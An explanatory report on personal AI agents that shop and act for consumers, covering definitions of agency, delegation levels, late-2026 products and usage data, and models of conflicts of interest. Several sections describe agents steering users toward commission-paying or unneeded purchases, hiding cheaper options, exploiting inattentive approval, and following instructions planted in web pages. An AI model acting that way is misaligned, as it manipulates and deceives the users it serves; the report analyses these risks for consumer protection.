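# AI agents that act for consumers: what makes them agentic and whether they promote harmful use

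## What makes a consumer AI product agentic

A personal AI agent is a consumer product that takes a goal from a person and carries out the steps itself, using tools such as a web browser, the person's online accounts or a payment card. Someone might tell it to renew a car insurance policy, book a week in Portugal within a budget, or cancel a gym membership. A chatbot would answer the same requests with advice, and the person would still have to do the work. Most of these agents run on large language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, but computer scientists were writing about software agents decades before these models existed.

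A person who hands the steps of a task to an agent also hands over many small choices, such as which shops to search, which offers to discard, and when to stop looking. The company that makes the agent and the businesses that sell through it have their own interests in those choices. This raises the worry that an agent that tries to increase sales or engagement (how often and how long a person uses a product, as measured by its maker) will lead its user to buy or use things to their own detriment. How seriously to take that worry depends first on what the agent can do without asking and on whose behalf it acts.

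### The agent loop

An agent works in a loop. It receives a goal, plans, acts through a tool, observes the result, and then continues or stops. If a user asks for running shoes under £80, the language model might plan to search four retailers, filter by size and price, compare reviews and check delivery dates. It then sends a query to a search tool. The software around the model, which developers call scaffolding, feeds back the results as text or as an image of the screen, and the model uses them to choose its next step. If the best pair has sold out in the user's size, the agent can revise its plan and search again, whereas a fixed script would fail or order the wrong size. The loop ends when the model judges that it has met the goal, reaches a limit on steps or spending, or needs input from the user.

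The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF) brings together the four UK regulators responsible for competition and consumer protection, finance, data protection and communications. Its foresight paper *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), which is not a statement of policy, treats an assistant as an agent if it uses the information it retrieves in a repeated cycle of planning and acting to complete a task of several steps. Looking up live prices, as many assistants can, is not enough on its own. The cycle requires some capacity to plan, access to tools, and memory.

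A tool is any outside software that the model can use, such as a calendar or a shop's checkout. Some agents use tools through an application programming interface (API), a structured channel between programs, while others use web pages much as a person does, by reading the screen and clicking. Tools limit what an agent can do, so giving the same model a payment card makes it, in practice, a different product.

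An agent uses memory to keep track of what it has already tried during a task. Memory can also carry information from one task to the next, such as a shoe size, a delivery address, or the user's tendency to accept the first suggestion. Memory and a standing instruction, which is permission to act later without asking again, together let an agent keep working when the user is away. A date or a price, rather than the user, then starts the loop.

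### Competing definitions

People have long disputed what "agent" means. Wooldridge and Jennings (1995), in *Intelligent agents*, a survey of the field, worried that the word might become a "noise" term, open to abuse and misuse. They distinguished a weak notion from a strong one. Under the weak notion, an agent is a computer system that operates without direct human intervention, interacts with other agents or people, responds to changes in its surroundings, and takes the initiative in pursuit of goals. The strong notion adds concepts normally applied to people, such as belief, intention and obligation. The two notions are separate meanings of the word, not points on a scale. In one of the imagined future scenes that open the survey, a digital assistant learns that a conference has accepted its user's paper, looks into travel without being asked, and returns with a summary of the cheapest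 options. This agent is modest by present standards because it takes the initiative but doesn't book anything.

*Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), from the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), describes an agent as a system that senses, decides and acts. This separates agents from older automation, which follows predefined rules, and from chatbots, which mainly generate replies. The CMA looks for a combination of features, since no single technical feature makes a product agentic: some independence from continuous supervision, pursuit of an outcome and not just an isolated task, reasoning over several steps, and potentially the ability to act across different services.

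The DRCF, of which the CMA is a member, published its paper three weeks later and uses "agentic" differently. It defines AI agents as "increasingly autonomous AI services that can directly impact real-world environments", and keeps "agentic AI" for systems in which several agents interact. *Emergence of Agentic AI* (Haque, Ridoy and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar distinction, using "agentic AI" for a group of agents coordinated by a central orchestrator. A single agent that buys shoes would be agentic AI in the CMA's sense but not in this narrower one. The CMA's sense is more useful for consumer products because shoppers don't know or care how many models a product uses. A product is therefore agentic if it can plan and take actions toward a goal with limited human direction, and the less direction it needs, the more agentic it is.

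Researchers who start from degrees have tried to say what it is that increases. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, decline to define agency as something a system has or lacks, and list four characteristics that raise it, especially in combination:

- underspecification, the degree to which the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it;
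- directness of impact, the degree to which its actions affect the world with no human in between;
- goal-directedness, the degree to which it acts as if its makers had built it for a particular quantifiable objective;
- long-term planning, the degree to which its decisions depend on one another over time or look far ahead.

A researcher using a search engine for a literature review types the queries, picks the papers and writes the notes. A more agentic system takes the topic and does all of that itself. A factory robot may run for months without an operator, but it has no agency under this definition because it stays inside the factory and affects only the thing it is making.

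*Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) draws four properties of agents from seven computer science definitions: autonomy, efficacy (the power to perceive and change an environment), goal complexity and generality. It grades each from 0 to 5. ChatGPT-3.5, a plain chatbot, scores 2 for autonomy, 2 for efficacy, 3 for goal complexity and 3 for generality. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a later model with tools, scores 3, 3, 4 and 3, which puts this early agent one point above the chatbot on three of the four scales. The comparison isn't controlled, because the systems differ in more than their tools, and both are now old. The efficacy scale fits shopping rather badly. It recognises simulated environments, physical ones, and "mediated" ones in which a person turns the system's output into action. An agent that charges a card online fits none of these, because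 it moves real money without touching a physical object or needing a human intermediary.

Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement. They distinguish five levels by the user's role. An operator directs everything, and the agent helps on demand. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent and can take over at any time. A consultant gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs a signature, and an observer can only watch the agent or switch it off. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), which adopts these five levels for agents that firms build in-house, traces the idea of such levels to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote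 control of undersea equipment, and compares it with the levels of driving automation.

These accounts disagree mainly about how autonomy relates to agency. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel treat autonomy as one component of agency. Chan and colleagues find that the term "autonomy" combines things that are better kept separate, and match it most closely to directness of impact. Feng and colleagues treat autonomy and agency as properties that designers can set separately. For example, a program that can only call a calculator but runs unsupervised in the background all day has little agency and much autonomy, while an agent with many tools that keeps stopping to ask has much agency and little autonomy. Their position makes it clearer than the others do that if autonomy is a design decision, a company chooses whether its consumer agent can buy things without asking, however capable the agent becomes.

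The DRCF cites the same five-level scheme but defines different levels: tool, assistant, operator, collaborator and autonomous actor. These rise in sophistication as well as autonomy, which Feng and colleagues wanted to keep separate. A tool, for example, has no memory, while an autonomous actor can improve itself. The two schemes also use "operator" differently. Feng and colleagues use it for the human who does most of the work at the lowest level, while the DRCF uses it for mid-level software that handles a bounded job from start to finish once the user has authorised it.

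Marketing uses the word "agent" even more loosely. In *Defining AI Agents*, Lassiter and Bent (2026) found no widely accepted definition as late as September 2026, and they compare the descriptions given by two leading AI companies. OpenAI describes agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic describes systems in which language models "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". A standing order at a bank would meet the first description but not the second. Researchers need a strict definition to compare systems, but a company that wants its product to sound capable does not, and no agreed standard constrains it. This looseness also causes problems for buyers. Lassiter and Bent cite a study by Shome and colleagues in which participants were unsure what an agent could do and what their own role was. Some misunderstood when they had to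 take over, and some hesitated to type a request because they could not tell how far the agent would go.

### Four degrees of delegation

The running shoes example shows why these scales matter more clearly than the scales themselves do. The request is always for a pair under £80, and only the amount delegated to the AI changes. The levels in the table are the closest matches.

| What the product does | What the user still decides | Level in the DRCF scheme | User's role in Feng and colleagues |
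|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends a pair | Which pair to buy, from whom, when, and whether to buy at all | Tool or assistant | Operator |
| Fills a basket | Whether to check out, and what to change first | Assistant | Collaborator |
| Buys after approval | Yes or no to one basket at one price | Operator | Approver |
| Buys unasked when the price falls | The rule, in advance; later, whether to cancel it or send the shoes back | Operator | Between approver and observer |

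When a product makes a recommendation, the user still makes every formal decision and can ignore the suggestion, but the product has chosen which options the user sees. If its search finds one option at £55 and another at £78, and it suggests only the second, the user never learns about the cheaper one.

Once the product fills a basket, the user's job changes from choosing to checking. The product has already selected the size, colour, retailer and delivery speed, and may have added an extra item, such as a pair of socks. Any mistake the user doesn't notice stays in the basket. A careful person can still fix everything in a minute at this point, but the result depends on their care in a way that it doesn't when they browse a shop.

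Buying after approval adds a step in which the agent must stop and get the user's consent before acting. Under Google's *Agent Payments Protocol (AP2)*, a technical standard for purchases by agents, a user who is present consents by cryptographically signing a "cart mandate" that fixes the exact items and price. The signature is good evidence of what the user agreed to, but it doesn't show whether the user considered alternatives. Feng and colleagues list meaningless rubber-stamping among the open problems of this level, and add that an agent whose objective conflicts with the user's could exploit that inattention to gradually win consent to riskier actions.

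An agent can buy something without asking first if the user has given it a standing instruction. The same protocol provides for this with an "intent mandate", which sets out the item's attributes, a price limit and the timing in advance. *Agents of Commerce*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the example of a buyer who wants a particular model of running shoe the moment it goes on sale. PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce* reports Google's own example, in which an agent watches a jacket in a chosen colour and buys it if the price drops below a threshold. The purchase may come weeks after the user's decision, and by then the user may have bought shoes elsewhere, hurt a knee or run short of cash. The instruction also can't cover everything. For example, "under £80" limits the price of a pair but not the number of pairs, so an agent that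 bought again at every sale would be following its instructions unless the user or the maker had added a limit on number.

The DRCF's operator level covers both of the last two rows, because a user can authorise either a particular purchase or a rule. For the person paying, the difference between those rows is arguably the largest in the table. A user who approves each purchase can reject a poor choice before paying for it, while a user who has given a standing instruction finds out afterwards, from the bank statement or the parcel.

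### Whose goal the agent pursues

An agent's principal is the party it acts for. Chan and colleagues take the idea from economics, where a principal delegates a task to an agent with different incentives and information. They treat humans as the principal and the algorithmic system as the agent. This is too simple for a consumer product because the people involved do not all want the same thing.

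The user gives the agent a goal by asking for something. The maker adds others through the measures it trains the model to increase, the instructions it ships with the product, and its commercial agreements. Since the maker can hardly measure whether a purchase did the user any good, it is likely to measure a proxy, such as clicks or completed sales. A seller can add a goal of its own by paying the maker for a better position, or by writing product pages to sway the agents that read them. The DRCF expects that agents may serve the objectives of the businesses that deploy them, possibly under undisclosed partnerships, and the CMA puts first on its list of risks that the agent may not be a "faithful servant".

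Software can meet every definition of an agent and still work for someone other than its user. Wooldridge and Jennings listed benevolence as an additional attribute, outside both their weak and strong notions of agency. Benevolence is the assumption that an agent has no conflicting goals and will always try to do what it is asked.

Suppose a user wants comfortable shoes under £80, the agent's maker earns commission on sales, and a retailer wants to clear last year's model. If that model suits the user's feet, all three benefit, and nobody could tell from the purchase which goal led to it. The goals can be distinguished only when they conflict, for instance when a better pair costs £60 and pays no commission. If the agent then moves the user toward the more expensive pair through ranking, wording, omission or persuasion, it is steering. Evidence about steering therefore has to come from situations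 in which the user's interest and someone else's favour different products. A record of satisfied customers is weak evidence of whether an agent steers.

### What counts as harmful use

Harmful use is use or consumption that damages the user, and it takes three forms. The first is excess, meaning more buying, spending or screen time than is good for the person. The second is use of a dangerous product, such as an unsafe slimming pill, which does harm even if the agent buys it once, cheaply and on request. The third is dependence on the agent itself. The CMA warns that people who delegate for long enough may become less able to notice errors, or to see that the agent's choices no longer match their preferences. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) notes that trust is growing as agents take on longer tasks with less oversight, and that one-sided dependence may follow.

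Excess is the hardest of these to define because it needs a standard. If whatever people freely do counts as what they want, nobody ever buys too much. In *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, the philosopher Barnaby Crook uses higher-order goals as the standard. These are goals a person chooses on reflection and revisits from time to time, such as health, work or relationships. On this account, a system is adversarial to its user if it behaves as if it were maximising some measure that depends on the user acting against those goals, even if nobody intended that result. Crook's main example is a video recommender trained to maximise watch time. It is highly goal-directed but has little autonomy, since it does nothing until someone opens the app. People do not recognise it as an agent, so they are not wary of it.

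The case suggests that excess requires very little delegation, so limiting a personal agent to recommendations would not remove the danger. But someone who gives errands to a personal agent at least knows it is there, even if its goals are hidden. *The AI Agent Index* observes that chatbots mostly do harm when a person acts on what they produce. A personal agent can also do harm directly, and one with a payment card can overspend without the user doing anything.

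Some other problems with agents, such as deliberate misuse and hijacking, can have similar results but are not harmful use in this sense. In deliberate misuse, the user knowingly directs the agent to a harmful end, usually at someone else's expense, as when a fraudster has it send fake invoices. If a person with a gambling problem tells an agent to top up a betting account, that is harmful use even though the goal came from the user, because the request is sincere and the user is the one harmed. In a hijacking, an outsider plants instructions, for example in the hidden text of a web page, and the agent follows them instead of the user's, so its goal comes from none of the three legitimate sources.

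Plain error is the hardest to separate. The CMA lists mistakes apart from unfaithfulness and notes that even a faithful agent can make them, and Chan and colleagues hold agency distinct from bugs. If an agent buys one overpriced pair of shoes, the cause could be a mistake or a goal such as earning commission. Looking at many purchases may help tell the two apart, since careless mistakes should sometimes favour the user and sometimes the shop, while a goal should push in one direction. But a consistent lean isn't conclusive, because an agent that tends to pick the first item on a page will favour whoever paid to be there, even if nobody gave it that goal.

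## What people use these agents for

People give personal agents many kinds of tasks, and only a small share end in a payment. Makers advertise help with shopping, travel, email, calendars, bills, research and negotiation. The risk of harm depends partly on which of these tasks people delegate, because an agent can steer only the choices it makes. An agent that sorts an inbox has little chance to overspend, while one that plans a holiday makes dozens of choices that sellers would like to influence.

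In *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents*, Shome, Krishnan and Das (2025) reviewed the marketing of 102 commercial agents and sorted the advertised uses into orchestration (roughly, getting things done), creation (making things) and insight (finding things out). Advertising is a poor guide to real use, however. The researchers then asked 31 people to attempt typical tasks of each kind with two popular agents, Operator and Manus. The participants were generally impressed, despite the confusion described earlier about what an agent could do.

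### The main products of late 2026

Meta launched Muse in the United States on 8 September 2026. Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026) describes an agent that "proactively helps people meet their goals and suggests ideas". According to *Meta launches Muse, a personal AI agent that books, buys and negotiates* (Constantin, 2026), Muse reads email, books travel, fills in forms and negotiates on the user's behalf. It remembers preferences between sessions, can turn a recipe video saved on Instagram into a shopping list, and keeps working after the user closes the app. Muse pays through Link, Stripe's payment service, after the user approves the total. There is a free version, and subscriptions cost $20 or $100 a month.

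OpenAI's equivalent is a set of agents called dots, which it added to ChatGPT three weeks later. OpenAI's *dots のご紹介* (2026), the Japanese version of the launch announcement, describes a dot as an always-on agent with its own cloud computer and connections to more than 4,000 apps. Users can reach it through ChatGPT, text messages or workplace chat. OpenAI says the product's real value is delivering finished work before the user has thought to ask for it. Many of the tasks are office work. CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent* lists scheduling meetings, arranging travel and debugging computer systems.

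Dots were at first available only to some paying customers, but OpenAI extended them to Plus subscribers worldwide on 2 December 2026. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives household examples. A dot might detect that an internet bill has gone up and look for a better deal, or monitor several websites for flats within a budget. It might find that a television the user bought a few weeks ago now costs $300 less, check the shop's price-match policy, and start a refund request once the user agrees.

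The company chose these examples to sell its product. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarises an early test by the journalist Casey Newton, which involved duller work and no purchases. Newton's dot declined a radio invitation that clashed with another appointment, drafted an email to a lawyer and answered questions from a bookkeeper. It also helped with an insurance broker's form, which required finding the lease, researching city websites and checking budget documents.

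Dots gained a way to pay on 13 November, when OpenAI released ChatGPT Wallet. OpenAI limited the first release to US subscribers on the more expensive Pro plan and requires a security check for every purchase (*Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026), the user adds a card once, then reviews the items, the total and the card before each purchase and approves it with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network issues a substitute card number, so neither the agent nor the shop receives the real one. OpenAI expects that users will eventually hand purchases over entirely, through standing instructions with limits on spending, category or period.

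Before ChatGPT Wallet, OpenAI had already tried to put a checkout into ChatGPT. Inquisitr's *ChatGPT Wallet lets AI agents shop and pay for Pro users* (2026) reports that OpenAI launched a feature called Instant Checkout in autumn 2025, soon moved away from it, and by March 2026 had introduced a redesigned tool for finding and comparing products.

Google has concentrated on the systems that connect agents to shops, such as its AP2 payment protocol. InternetUA's *ШІ-агенти вирішуватимуть, що купувати* (2026), a Ukrainian overview of the field, describes Google's Universal Cart, which launched in the United States in October 2026, collects items from different retailers in one basket and tracks their prices. *Meta's new AI can shop, choose and check out* (Sataua, 2026) reports that Amazon, Walmart, Disney and Uber also have AI shoppers.

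Muse and dots can both make payments and start work without a prompt, but at launch neither could pay without the user's approval. Even when the user makes the final decision, an unprompted suggestion changes their part in the purchase. In the running shoes example, the user wanted shoes and the agent went to find them. Meta's promotional image for Muse includes the sample message "Halloween is coming up. Want me to order costumes?" Here the idea of buying something comes from the agent, and the user only has to agree. A parent who had forgotten the date may be grateful, but one who would have reused last year's costumes may now buy new ones. Unprompted help doesn't have to increase consumption, though, since OpenAI's examples of the internet bill and the television would both save the user money.

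### The Perplexity study

The most detailed data on what people ask a general-purpose agent to do come from a company's own records. In *The Adoption and Usage of AI Agents*, Yang, Yonack and colleagues (2025) studied Comet, a web browser with a built-in agent made by the AI search company Perplexity. Their data cover millions of desktop users and hundreds of millions of queries from 9 July to 22 October 2025. They classified all the agentic queries from a random sample of 100,000 people who had used the agent. A query counted as agentic if the agent carried out a task on a website or in an app rather than just answering a question.

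| Topic | Share of agentic queries | Typical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity and workflow | 36% | Editing documents, managing accounts, email, calendars, banking |
| Learning and research | 21% | Coursework, finding and summarising research |
| Media and entertainment | 16% | Social media, videos, music, online games |
| Shopping and commerce | 10% | Searching for products and discounts, filling baskets, buying |
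| Travel, careers and everything else | about 17% | Flights, hotels, restaurants, job applications |

Personal use made up 55% of the queries, work 30% and education 16%. Shopping for goods was the second-largest of the narrower categories at 9%, behind courses at 13%. Although the agent could make purchases, shoppers more often used it to search for and filter products, which accounted for 6% of all queries. Making a purchase was not among the five most frequent tasks.

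The most common task, at 9%, was help with course exercises. If harmful use includes dependence on the agent, this may be a bigger concern than shopping. A student who has an agent complete an exercise gets what they asked for but may lose the practice the exercise was meant to give. The data don't distinguish between students who wanted the finished exercise and those who wanted a hint. Perplexity had opened Comet to university students worldwide on 3 September 2025, near the start of many academic years, which probably raised the share of coursework.

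Other features of the sample limit how far the shares apply to consumers in general. When Comet launched, access required a $200-a-month subscription or an invitation from a waiting list, and the browser opened to everyone only in the last three weeks of the study. The first group of users made, on average, nine times as many agentic queries as those who joined at general release. The shares count queries, not people, so heavy early users have more influence on them. People in digital technology jobs made up 28% of adopters. Five of the six authors also worked for Perplexity, although this matters less for a count of topics than for a judgment of quality.

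As people gained experience, their queries shifted away from travel and media toward productivity, learning and careers. Perhaps people first try an agent on a flight search because the results are easy to check, then keep using it for weekly chores. If so, usage data from the first weeks of a product such as Muse will overstate how much people eventually shop with it.

Newer research mostly concerns work. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) uses OpenAI's records of Codex, an agent that began as a programming tool and now handles other work too. It found that individuals use Codex in varied ways, often without making it much a part of their routines. *How are AI agents used?* (2026), a study of 177,000 software tools built for agents, reviewed earlier evidence and concluded that people use agents in many fields, but that agents that can take actions are concentrated in computer-based tasks and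 occupations. It also notes that most of this evidence comes from US platforms. A second study by Perplexity and Harvard covers knowledge work. PPC Land's *Perplexity co-authored the study that praises its own AI agents* points out that three of the study's four authors work for Perplexity and that the study favours the company's newer paid agent over its older free assistant. For private errands, the Comet figures remain the best available, though they predate both Muse and dots.

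### What makers disclose

If usage data are scarce, consumers might learn more from what companies publish about their products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) records 45 pieces of information about each of 30 widely used agents, as of the end of 2025. The researchers used public documents, demonstrations and emails with developers, and did not test the agents. Twelve of the 30 makers advertised research and summarising, eleven advertised automation of business processes, and seven stressed operating websites to fill in forms, order goods or make bookings.

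The researchers found public information for most of the 1,350 entries, but 135 of the 240 entries on safety were blank. Among browser agents, the type most suited to shopping on ordinary websites, 24 of 40 safety entries were blank. Makers of 25 of the 30 agents published no results from internal safety tests. A company with a blank entry may still have tested its product, but outsiders have no way to know. The researchers gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, and only four companies replied with substantive comments.

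Differences in how much agents do alone were easier to document. ChatGPT Agent, an earlier OpenAI product, needed the user's approval for sensitive steps such as checkout, whereas Comet continued on its own once the user had started it. But when leading AI companies publish safety reports, they concentrate on catastrophic risks, autonomy and misuse, and a shopper could read one without learning whether the agent tends to find cheaper products.

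### Muse's growth and the 2026 holiday season

By 22 September, two weeks after its launch, Muse was at the top of Apple's App Store, ahead of ChatGPT, according to CBS News' *Meta's Muse personal agent is a hit*. EconoTimes' *Meta’s Muse Reaches Estimated 10.2 Million U.S. Downloads* (2026) reports that the analytics company Sensor Tower estimated US downloads at more than 10 million within 40 days, a mark that only 11 other apps had reached. Advertising contributed to this growth, and Sensor Tower estimated that Muse accounted for 39% of Meta's October advertising spending up to that point.

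Many people who downloaded Muse soon stopped using it. Sensor Tower estimated that 30% of new users in the United States were still active seven days later. According to internal Meta figures in The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users*, some weeks after the launch more than 3 million people prompted Muse at least once a week, and more than 4 million used it in some way. Those who used it without prompting it might include people who read its suggestions or let earlier tasks run. Neither figure measures how many people bought anything.

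The first data on purchases come from the Christmas shopping season. *More Than Half Of Shoppers Used AI On Black Friday* (Manic, 2026) reports that over half of Black Friday shoppers used AI to choose what to buy, but that AI agents placed only about one order in 6,150. The true number may be higher, because shops can't always recognise an agent. Staufer and colleagues found that six of their 30 agents looked to websites much like an ordinary person's browser. But even if shops had missed nine out of ten agent orders, agents would have placed only about one order in 615.

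AI had much more influence earlier in the process. Adobe's *U.S. Cyber Monday Hits Record $15.6 Billion Online* (2026) draws on the software company's records of visits to US retail sites. Visits that began with a click on a link in an AI service rose 91% from the previous Cyber Monday. They were 72% more likely to end in a purchase than visits from other sources, up from 17% more likely a year earlier. These visitors followed a link and then shopped for themselves, so the figures don't measure how many agents bought anything.

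They also don't show that AI makes people buy more. Someone who looks at five shops and buys from one makes a purchase on 20% of their visits. If a chatbot does the comparison and sends the same person straight to the right shop, the rate rises to 100%, even though they buy the same thing. That can't be the whole explanation, because Adobe also found that visitors from AI services spent 94% more time browsing than others and viewed 47% more pages, which we wouldn't expect from people who had already decided. These visitors may be keener shoppers to begin with, or the AI may have made them keener, and Adobe's data fit either explanation.

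### Asking for advice and handing over the card

Surveys suggest that people distinguish clearly between letting AI help them choose and letting it spend. Sataua reports a survey by the fashion trade publication *Vogue Business*, but doesn't give the sample size, the date or the exact questions. Only 31% of respondents said they would outsource shopping to an AI agent, even one that understood their taste and knew their purchase history, and 72% would not share their card details. But just 24% trusted chatbots' recommendations and summaries, so advice seems hardly more popular than delegation. Perhaps people will take advice they don't trust because they can check it.

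The survey's sponsor covers fashion, where many people enjoy choosing, and more than half the respondents had never used AI to shop for fashion or beauty. Answers about household chores could well be different. *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents* (2026) asked participants about agents that would handle their energy choices, which most people want to spend little time on. Their views were mostly very positive, and one said they could not understand energy tariffs and would happily let AI find the best one. Even so, all of them at first preferred an agent that gave advice and acted only with explicit permission. Some could imagine giving it more independence as it earned their trust, and some doubted agents supplied by energy companies, which have an interest in the choice. The researchers had deliberately recruited people who already used AI, so this caution did not come from unfamiliarity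 with it.

The preference is sensible. A user can ignore a bad recommendation and lose only a few minutes, but a bad purchase costs money immediately and may have to be returned or disputed with the bank. Delegating payment also means trusting more parties, since the agent has to read the product page correctly, its maker has to protect the card, and the shop has to honour the order. Sataua adds that some respondents feared losing control of their spending if buying became too automatic. Protecting the card number does not address this fear, which is about overspending rather than fraud.

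The Black Friday figure reflects limited access as well as reluctance. Two weeks earlier, OpenAI had opened ChatGPT Wallet only to US Pro subscribers, and some retailers, including Amazon, were blocking outside agents, as Marketplace's *Some retailers try blocking agentic AI shoppers* (2026) reports. Many people who would have let an agent pay had no practical way to do it. As payment becomes easier, the number of real orders could rise quickly even if people's answers to survey questions about hypothetical agents don't change.

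### What a usage record leaves out

None of these figures measures whether the people who used agents were better off. If someone asks an agent for a television, approves its choice at $700 and keeps it, the agent maker's record will contain a request, an approval and a completed order. The record would be the same if an equally good set had cost $550 in another shop, or if the person had been content with their old television until the agent mentioned a sale. To tell these cases apart, a researcher would need to know what the person would have done without the agent, which the record doesn't include.

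Comparing users with non-users doesn't solve this, because people choose whether to use an agent. Comet's users differed from other people in occupation, and adoption was higher in richer and better-educated countries. If these users saved more money than average, the agent might not be the cause.

Measures of continued use are just as ambiguous. Someone may return to an agent every day because it saves them an hour or because following its suggestions has become a habit. They may also stop using it because it failed or because it has cancelled the only subscription they wanted to end. Even good advice can be scored as a failure. If an agent persuades its user not to buy a television, a company that counts completed orders will score it below an agent that made the sale.

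Researchers also see less detail about each case than the company's records contain. The Codex study used automated classifiers to protect privacy, so nobody read the underlying messages. Yang and colleagues likewise reduced each query to a topic and one or more tasks. Their label "make product purchase" covers both a replacement kettle and a fifth pair of running shoes.

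## Why an agent might serve engagement or sales instead of its user

Economic theory gives reasons to expect a conflict of interest between an agent and its user, though usage records can't show whose interests the agent served. In the principal-agent problem, an agent often knows more about a choice than the person it acts for and may want a different outcome. *Welfare-Opaque Income* (2026), a paper on taxation and AI agents, cites work going back to 1982 on delegation under these conditions.

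People use agents to avoid making every choice themselves, so they can't check every choice an agent makes. *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment* (2025) models a person who can either put in the effort to understand a decision properly or hand it to an AI. If the decision is hard enough, the AI does better even though it is biased and knows nothing about the individual. But people who misjudge how closely the AI shares their preferences will sometimes delegate when they shouldn't.

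An approval step helps only in part. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) cites evidence that AI suggestions influence what people write and the opinions they express, even when they keep the final say. It also notes that shared goals are important in agency theory wherever a principal can't fully monitor an agent. A shopper who sees only one basket and a "buy" button can't fully monitor the shopping agent.

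The company that makes an agent earns money from subscriptions, advertising or commission, which depend on renewals, views and completed orders. If developers train a model to increase one of these measures, it may learn to produce more orders or longer sessions at the user's expense, even if nobody at the company decided to mislead customers.

The maker also learns things that a shop would like to know. For example, a user who asks for shoes "under £80" reveals that they might pay £79. Sellers who use personal data to set prices are practising surveillance pricing. Consumer Federation of America's *No Matter How Cute They Look, AI Agents Are Not Your Friends* calls agents a dream scenario for this practice because sellers get "more data, more trust, more access, and even less responsibility".

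### A worked example

Suppose an agent can buy either of two pairs of shoes. Pair A is worth 10 to the user after subtracting its price, and earns the agent's maker a commission of 1. Pair B is worth 8 and earns a commission of 4. The agent scores each pair by adding its value to the user and the commission multiplied by a weight, w, then picks the pair with the higher score.

| Option | Value to user | Payment to maker | Score if w = 0.5 | Score if w = 1 |
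|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair A | 10 | 1 | 10.5 | 11 |
| Pair B | 8 | 4 | 10 | 12 |

The agent switches to B when 8 + 4w is greater than 10 + w, which happens when w exceeds 2/3. The maker then gains 3 and the user loses 2. In general, the agent switches when w exceeds the user's loss divided by the maker's gain.

The value of w describes how the agent behaves, whatever mixture of training and instructions produced that behaviour, so nobody has to write it into the software. It is also hard to detect, because an agent with w at 0.6 would choose A every time in a test with these two pairs and look perfectly loyal. If B were replaced with a pair worth 9.9 that also pays 4, the same agent would switch, because the threshold would fall to about 0.03. Steering should therefore appear first among products that are almost equally good, where each user loses little and has the least reason to complain.

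Even a user who loses the full 2 points may be pleased, because pair B is still a decent pair of shoes. If the user's own search would have found a pair worth 7, the agent has left them better off by 1 point. They would feel cheated only if they knew about pair A, and the agent can choose not to mention it.

An agent with a conflict of interest can still be better than no agent. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) argues that delegating a particular type of problem to a moderately misaligned AI can be rational if the AI's accuracy or reach brings a large enough gain. Delegating everything, however, requires near-perfect alignment.

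In the example so far, the user only gets a worse deal, which falls short of harmful use. Adding the option to buy nothing extends the example to overbuying. Suppose the user already owns good running shoes, so another pair would be worth −1 to them after its price. Buying nothing is worth 0 to the user and pays the maker 0. If the new pair pays the maker 4, the agent will recommend it when 4w is greater than 1, so when w is above 1/4. An agent with w at 0.5 would choose the better of A and B for its user but would still sell them shoes they don't need. Paying the same commission on every product would remove the maker's reason to prefer B to A, but the maker would still earn more from a sale than from no sale.

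### When more use means less welfare

The agent in the example knows what its user values, but a real agent has to infer this, largely from what the user does. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) shows that this inference can go badly wrong even if a company wants only to make its users happy.

They compare an online platform to the host of a party. A guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of crisps may want more, or may hope the host will take the bowl away. A host who judges only by how much the guest eats will refill the bowl either way.

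Kleinberg and colleagues model a person as having two parts. System 1 is impulsive and reacts to whatever is in front of it. System 2 is reflective, looks ahead and decides whether to visit the platform at all. They treat system 2's preferences as the person's real ones. The person consumes items, such as videos, one after another. While system 2 is still interested, each item is worth v to it on average. Consuming any item means giving up W, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. After each item, system 2 wants to continue with probability q. But with probability p, system 1 is drawn to the next item, and the person continues whether or not system 2 wants to. In the model, p is the "moreishness" of the content.

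A session therefore has two phases. In the first, system 2 is still interested and gains v − W per item, for 1/(1 − q) items on average. In the second, it wants to leave but system 1 keeps going, for p/(1 − p) items on average, each of which costs W and brings nothing. Adding the phases gives:

- expected use = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)
- expected welfare = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If expected welfare is negative, system 2 stays away and both figures are zero. With v at 3, W at 1 and q at 0.5, the formulas give these results:

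| Moreishness (p) | Items consumed | Welfare |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 6 | 0 |
| Above 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

As the content becomes more moreish, the person's use triples while their welfare falls to zero. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that, whenever only moreishness varies, use peaks exactly where welfare reaches zero. If the content becomes slightly more moreish than that, the person abruptly quits, as someone might delete an account they had been using for hours a day.

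The company can't predict this from usage data such as session length. Content with no moreishness and a q of 0.8 would also lead people to consume five items on average, but their welfare would be 10 instead of 1.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that maximising engagement comes close to maximising users' welfare if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. They also show that the two can diverge even when users aren't impulsive, if content holds people longer but is worth less per item, like a long series of instructional videos that could have been one short one. An agent that takes ten messages to book a table would score well on engagement for the same reason.

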